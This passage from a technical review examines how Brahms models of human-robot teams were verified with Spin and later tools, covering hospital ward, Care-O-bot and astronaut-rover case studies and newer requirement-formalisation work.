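When the first check failed, Stocker traced the problem to the patient, who didn't notice when the robot took his jug away to fill it and carried on drinking. After the robot set the water level to full, the patient immediately overwrote it with a level based on his outdated belief. Suppose a full jug holds 1,000 units, and the patient believes that his contains 150. The robot sets the water-level fact to 1,000. The patient drinks 50, works out that 100 must be left, and sets the fact to 100. The jug is low again just after the robot filled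 it, and the alarm will eventually sound.

Stocker changed the model so that this couldn't happen, but the check failed again. The monitor measured how long a jug had been low, but it could time only one jug at once, and at one point in the run several were running out together. He had each patient time their own jug instead, and R1 then held.

Both faults were in the model. In a real ward, a patient's mistaken belief can't empty a jug, and the monitor counted only so that Spin could check a deadline. Similarly, in the home care scenario, the robot at one stage never cleared the plates because Stocker had written a guard condition incorrectly. These episodes are good evidence that the method finds mistakes in a model, including ones its author hasn't noticed, but weaker evidence that it finds mistakes in how a team works. The closest example of the latter in either case study is the two-hour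 limit on the care worker's duties, which Stocker looked for by varying the duration himself.

### A heart attack on every run

P1 says that patient one eventually has a heart attack:

◇(patient one has a heart attack)

Stocker included P1 for the same reason as T1 in the home care study. Several other properties begin "if there is a heart attack" and would hold trivially if none occurred. But Spin confirms a formula only if it holds on every run, so if P1 held as printed, patient one had a heart attack in every run of the model, which is more than showing that one can happen.

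This is odd, because the thesis describes the heart attack as non-deterministic, with thoughtframes determining at certain hours whether one happens. If the outcome could be "no attack" every time, some run would have no heart attack and P1 would fail. Either the model made an attack certain and varied only its timing, or Spin checked something other than the printed formula. In the first case, the results don't cover an ordinary day on the ward, when no one has a heart attack. Stocker could have shown that a heart attack was possible by checking □¬(heart attack) and letting Spin find a counterexample. The model could then have included days without one.

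Stocker added the heart attack thoughtframes one at a time to see how much non-determinism the tool could handle, and three exhausted the memory. Three thoughtframes allow only three possible times for an attack to begin, plus a day without an attack, which P1 excludes. Ties between workframes can add more runs, but somebody could still simulate each version of the emergency by hand. An exhaustive search is most valuable when there are too many runs for that, and the translated ward model ran out of memory long before it had that many.

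The home care scenario had memory problems too, even on deterministic runs, because the translation creates surplus states. The deterministic wrappers partly solved this, but in the hospital scenario Stocker also had to keep non-determinism to a minimum. He concluded that checking any larger model would need further work on the tool. Neither scenario uses Brahms's "foreach" variables, which repeat a piece of work for every matching agent, or detectables that put work into impasse.

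## Later tools, care robots and rover teams, 2013 to 2026

Many of the surplus states that exhausted the computer's memory came from expressing the Brahms rules in PROMELA. In 2013 Hunter, Raimondi, Rungta and Stocker published a tool for NASA that expressed the same rules, the Liverpool semantics, as a Java program. They explored the program with Java Pathfinder, which follows one option at each choice, then goes back and tries the others. The tool keeps only the states that matter to the model, such as those with a new belief or fact, and passes them to an existing model checker. A loop counter can therefore change a thousand times between two belief updates without adding a state.

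Stocker compared the two tools on the home care model. The Java Pathfinder tool produced 511 states in under a minute, and checking ten properties on them took 2 seconds. He gives a time of about 5 minutes for the direct translation, where one property alone stored 137,545 states and used about 1 GB of memory. The 5-minute figure is inconsistent with timings elsewhere in his thesis, where the properties H1 and M1 took about 21 minutes in total. The state counts aren't directly comparable, because Spin also counts the positions of the automaton that represents the property. But such an automaton is usually small and could explain only a little of the roughly 270-fold difference.

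Because both tools follow the same semantics, comparing their results can reveal a programming error in one of them, but not an error in the semantics. The NASA group also applied its tool to a model of Air France 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings failed and the autopilot disconnected.

### Rules from a working robot

The Liverpool group kept using its own translator. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), including Fisher but not Dennis, applied it to the rules of a physical robot, a Care-O-bot. This commercial "robot butler" had an arm, a tray and a synthesised voice. It worked in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a three-bedroom suburban house with more than 50 sensors.

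The robot's behaviour was determined by a database of 31 default rules, each with a condition and a list of actions. For example, if the tray was raised and empty, the robot turned the light yellow, lowered the tray and turned the light white. A workframe has almost the same form, so most rules became one workframe each. Rules for asking the person a question needed more than one. When somebody sat down to watch television, for instance, one workframe offered three options on a tablet and others handled the answer.

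The model also needed a person. In the 2014 version, the simulated day ran from noon to 6 p.m., and at each point the person could watch television, go to the living room, go to the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. Spin confirmed four properties:

1. If the robot believes that the person has told it to go to the kitchen, it will eventually go there.
2. The same holds for the sofa in the living room.
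3. If the sofa is occupied and the television is on, the robot will eventually come to the sofa and ask whether the person wants to watch together.
4. If it is 5 p.m., the robot will eventually believe that the person's medicine is due.

In the notation used earlier, the kitchen property is:

□(B_Robot(B_Person(robot sent to kitchen)) ⇒ ◇ B_Robot(robot in kitchen))

Every part of this formula is a belief. The group assumed that the sensors were perfectly accurate and that every agent therefore believed whatever was true, so the model did not cover faulty sensors. The medicine property also does not fully capture the underlying requirement that the robot should remind the person, because a robot that believed the medicine was due and said nothing would still satisfy the formula.

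The checks took 20 to 31 seconds but needed 10 to 12 GB of memory on a laptop with 16 GB. Webster and colleagues expected that adding more rules would probably exhaust the laptop's memory.

### Three more realistic residents

Two years later, in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016) extended the day to 9 p.m. and worked on the model of the person. They also narrowed the television property to cases where somebody had occupied the sofa for an hour and the robot had not yet asked. The robot's rules were deterministic, so all branching came from the person, and a proof about the robot was only as reliable as the model of the person.

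To improve that model, they used a log of one resident's activities over about four and a half days. Software inferred each activity from the sensors. If the person was in bed and the bedroom lamp had been off for at least five seconds, for example, it recorded that the person was asleep. The group then built three new versions of the person:

- **A replay of the log.** A Java program turned the 569 log entries into more than 500 workframes, each of which started at the recorded time. Brahms ran the result in 10 seconds, but Spin couldn't load it, because the translator had produced more than the 255 symbolic names that Spin allows in one declaration. The longest extract that worked covered the first 21 hours.
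- **A free choice of activities.** The person could choose from 26 activities, 22 of them from the log, in any order.
- **Overlapping activities.** Real activities overlap, as when somebody sits in the dining area, eats a meal and takes medicine. The group treated each combination found in the log as a single activity, which gave 133 to choose from.

All four properties held in every version. The table gives the range of results across the four.

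| Model of the person | Options | States | Memory (MB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 6 | 652,573–746,497 | 10,132–11,596 | 20.3–30.7 |
| 2016, before refinement | 6 | 302,160–576,317 | 399–410 | 9.7–18.0 |
| Replay of the log | 1 | 45,272–114,501 | 674–1,463 | 3.3–8.4 |
| Free choice | 26 | 1,122,836–1,300,161 | 1,118–1,223 | 104–111 |
| Overlapping activities | 133 | 4,248,201–4,587,998 | 5,354–6,190 | 848–872 |

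Webster and colleagues attribute the savings since 2014 to hash compression, a Spin option that stores a short code for each state instead of the whole state. That explains the drop in memory from about 16 kilobytes per state to little more than one, but not why the number of states halved while the simulated day grew longer. Something else in the model had probably changed. Hash compression also carries a very small risk that Spin will skip a state because its code matches that of a different one.

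The replay contains only one run, so checking it exhaustively adds little to an ordinary simulation. It is useful mainly for comparison with what the real robot did during the same 21 hours, which Webster and colleagues propose but don't report having done. The version with 133 activities is the most demanding test of the robot, but it includes only combinations that one resident happened to produce in less than five days.

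### Doing without the Brahms model

Dixon, Webster and colleagues criticised their group's own method in *The fridge door is open*, a follow-up to the 2014 study. Somebody first had to build a Brahms model, and the translation then included features of Brahms that the robot's rules never used, which made the models unnecessarily large and slow to check. The 2014 model also left out the priority, between 0 and 90, that the robot's control system gave each behaviour in its database, and the ability of more urgent behaviours to interrupt some of the others.

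Brahms workframes have priorities and can suspend one another, so the modellers could have represented both but chose not to. The 2016 study may not have corrected this omission, since it gives the workframes for lowering the tray and watching television the same priority, 10, whereas the robot's database gave the television behaviour 30.

Dixon and colleagues didn't use Brahms and translated the rules by hand into the input language of NuSMV, another model checker. One variable recorded which behaviour was due to run and another which step it had reached. Rather than model a person, they let the doorbell, the fridge door and the television switch on or off at any moment, so several behaviours could become due at once. The model had 130,593 reachable states, a fifth of the 2014 figure, and each check took between 6 and 13 seconds.

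None of the properties proved in 2014 could be proved again in this model. Going to the kitchen had priority 40 and could be interrupted, while answering the doorbell had priority 70. In the 2014 model, the doorbell never rang and only one behaviour could become due at a time, so nothing competed with the person's instruction.

An "eventually" property can fail here for two reasons. On some runs the doorbell may ring so often that the robot never gets to the kitchen, which is little evidence of a problem in a real house. An instruction may also be lost for good. The behaviour that warns of an open fridge door cancels any instruction to go to the charger, the table or the sofa, and then offers the person new options. If the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds when somebody sends the robot to the sofa, the warning runs first and the robot may never go. The designers may have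 intended this, but it violates the sofa property as stated in 2014. The paper includes no counterexamples to show which explanation applies.

Both sets of results can be correct for their own models, so the comparison doesn't show that Spin or the translator made a mistake. It does show how much the 2014 proofs depended on the house being quiet. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the hand translation was also slow to write and error-prone, and that it left out most of the timing. They wanted eventually to translate the robot's database into a model checker's language automatically, without going through Brahms.

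### The astronaut and the rover

Dennis returned to the method in 2020, in a paper with Webster, Dixon, Fisher, Stocker and Sierhuis. The paper concerns a rover that must respond when an astronaut changes plans. Webster and colleagues based their scenario on a field test NASA held in the Mojave Desert in 1999.

The rover has six roles that compete for its time. It scouts for places to survey, films the astronaut, helps collect rock samples, carries construction tools, monitors the astronaut leaving or entering the habitat, and checks the habitat's structure while the astronaut is inside. The astronaut can build, survey, ask for a video, leave the habitat, return to it, or do something that doesn't involve the rover.

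Each of the astronaut's activities uses two workframes. For construction, the astronaut considers building in the first and has a 25% chance of deciding to do it. In the second, the astronaut tells the rover, moves to the site and works there for an hour. The message stands in for a monitoring system that could infer what the astronaut was doing. The rover then forms a goal to help. Its workframes contain up to five detectables, each of which aborts the rover's current activity if the astronaut switches to something else.

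The first version of the model covered a 12-hour working day and was too complex to check in a reasonable time. The group cut the day to five hours, arguing that the other seven only repeated the same choices. That is reasonable as long as no effects build up during the day. A battery that ran low in the ninth hour, for example, would show up only in the longer version.

To validate the model, the group checked that the astronaut could choose each of the six activities, using formulas of the form ◇B_Astronaut(goal). Read strictly, these formulas raise the same problem as the heart attack property P1, because an activity with a 25% chance each time need not occur on every run. According to the paper, these checks were "reachability-style", and only the other properties required a search of the entire state space. For each activity, Spin therefore probably looked for a single run that reached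 it.

The remaining four properties were about the rover, and Spin confirmed all of them:

| If the astronaut ... | the rover will eventually ... | States | Memory (MB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does something without the rover | plan a survey of its own | 1,348,495 | 9,420 | 37.9 |
| plans construction | plan to assist | 1,160,503 | 8,140 | 31.7 |
| decides to leave the habitat | believe that it is sending video | 1,498,157 | 10,439 | 70.3 |
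| is in the habitat | plan to monitor the habitat | 1,105,121 | 7,762 | 30.4 |

Three of these formulas require only that the rover forms a goal. If a detectable aborted the construction work a moment later, the property would still hold. The video property goes further, but it has no deadline. The group describes leaving the habitat as high-risk because the airlock loses pressure, yet the formula would allow the video to start after the astronaut was already outside. A formula tied to the danger itself would be more useful:

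□(airlock depressurising ⇒ B_Rover(sending video))

Webster and colleagues say that a realistic model would need more conflicting and overlapping activities, and perhaps several astronauts and rovers, which would make verification more demanding. They describe the translator as still "at a relatively early stage of development", much as the 2014 paper did. One of the remedies they suggest is a Java Pathfinder-based model checker for agent programs. They don't cite the 2013 tool, which Stocker co-authored and which had already used Java Pathfinder on Brahms.

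### Other approaches up to 2026

The Care-O-bot and rover studies used the translator on Brahms models. Other work on human-robot teams, including some that involved the same researchers, has addressed the same difficulties with different methods.

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), including Dixon and Fisher, studied a robot that hands an object to a person in a factory. They built a model by hand for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and combined it with simulations and experiments on a real robot. Simulations cover fewer runs than a model checker but in more physical detail, and experiments cover very few runs but under real conditions. If the three methods give different results for a requirement, at least one of the models or statements of the requirement needs correcting. Webster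 and colleagues found such differences and revised their models until the results agreed. This partly addresses a problem in the Care-O-bot studies, where all four versions of the person gave the same result and there was nothing outside the models to check it against. The 2020 rover paper recommends the same combination.

Statistical model checking gives up the exhaustive search. It runs a model many times at random and estimates how likely a property is to hold. Lestingi and colleagues used it in 2020 on models of service robots and people in healthcare, as Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues report in *Plenty to FRET About* (2026). The number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate will be within ε of the true probability, with a chance of error of at most δ, after

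N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, N is 18,445. A model too large for Spin could still be simulated that often. But a failure that occurs once in a million runs would probably not appear in the sample, and finding such failures was the reason for model checking Brahms in the first place.

A robot can also check requirements while it works. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, did this for a robot that helps people put on a jacket. They model the task as a Markov chain, in which each step has a probability, and work out formulas for the requirements in advance. During dressing, the system inserts up-to-date values into the formulas and adjusts the robot's decisions. As a simple illustration, suppose that a sleeve snags with probability p on each try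 and the robot can try twice. The probability of success is 1 − p². If p is 0.1, this is 99%. If the person keeps moving and p rises to 0.4, it falls to 84%, and the robot may need to slow down or ask for help. The Brahms translator cannot do this, because it ignores probabilities and finishes running before the robot starts.

Dennis, now at the University of Manchester, has recently moved towards studying the requirements themselves. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, including Dennis and Fisher, sorted 361 requirements from standards and research papers into 21 categories. They tested the categories on another 448 requirements from 19 sources and could place 412 of them. Only one of the 448 was about recovering from a failure, and four were about overriding the robot or shutting it down. The Care-O-bot and rover properties have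 the same gap, since none covers a robot that breaks down. The five experts interviewed for the study also warned against assuming that people always comply, and this warning applies equally to Brahms models of staff who follow procedures.

Chakraborty and colleagues formalised 146 requirements for robot-assisted dressing, which Taylor, Dennis and others had drawn from a hazard analysis. They used FRET, a NASA tool that translates requirements from restricted English into temporal logic. For example, a requirement can state that upon loss of user tracking the robot shall immediately satisfy "motion stopped". Generating the formula from the English removes one source of the mismatches in Stocker's thesis, where he wrote the two separately. But FRET can't supply missing facts, so where a requirement called for corrective action "in a timely manner", an expert on the dressing robot had to help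 set the limit at 30 seconds.

After splitting some requirements and merging duplicates, they had 117. Of these, 44 use the timing "immediately" and 38 use "before". Only three use "eventually", and another four get that meaning by default. Almost all the Care-O-bot and rover properties rely on "eventually", but an astronaut in an airlock or a patient waiting for medicine also needs help by a certain time. The dressing requirements may still be unusually urgent, because dressing involves close physical contact.

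FRET also found contradictions between requirements before anyone had built a model of the robot to check. One required the robot to confirm an ambiguous command immediately. Another required it to use several channels, such as speech and a screen, before confirming an incomplete spoken command. If a spoken command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot may be unable to meet both requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a correction but don't report whether it removed every conflict, and they leave verification of the robot's behaviour to future work.

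Neither of these 2026 papers uses the translator. Both mention Brahms in a sentence on related work, as a language for "semi-formal" descriptions of teams in space. Chakraborty and colleagues cite the 2020 rover study there, but not the 2012 paper that introduced the translator. "Semi-formal" fits Brahms as NASA documented it in 2009, but does not account for the formal semantics that the Liverpool group published in 2011.
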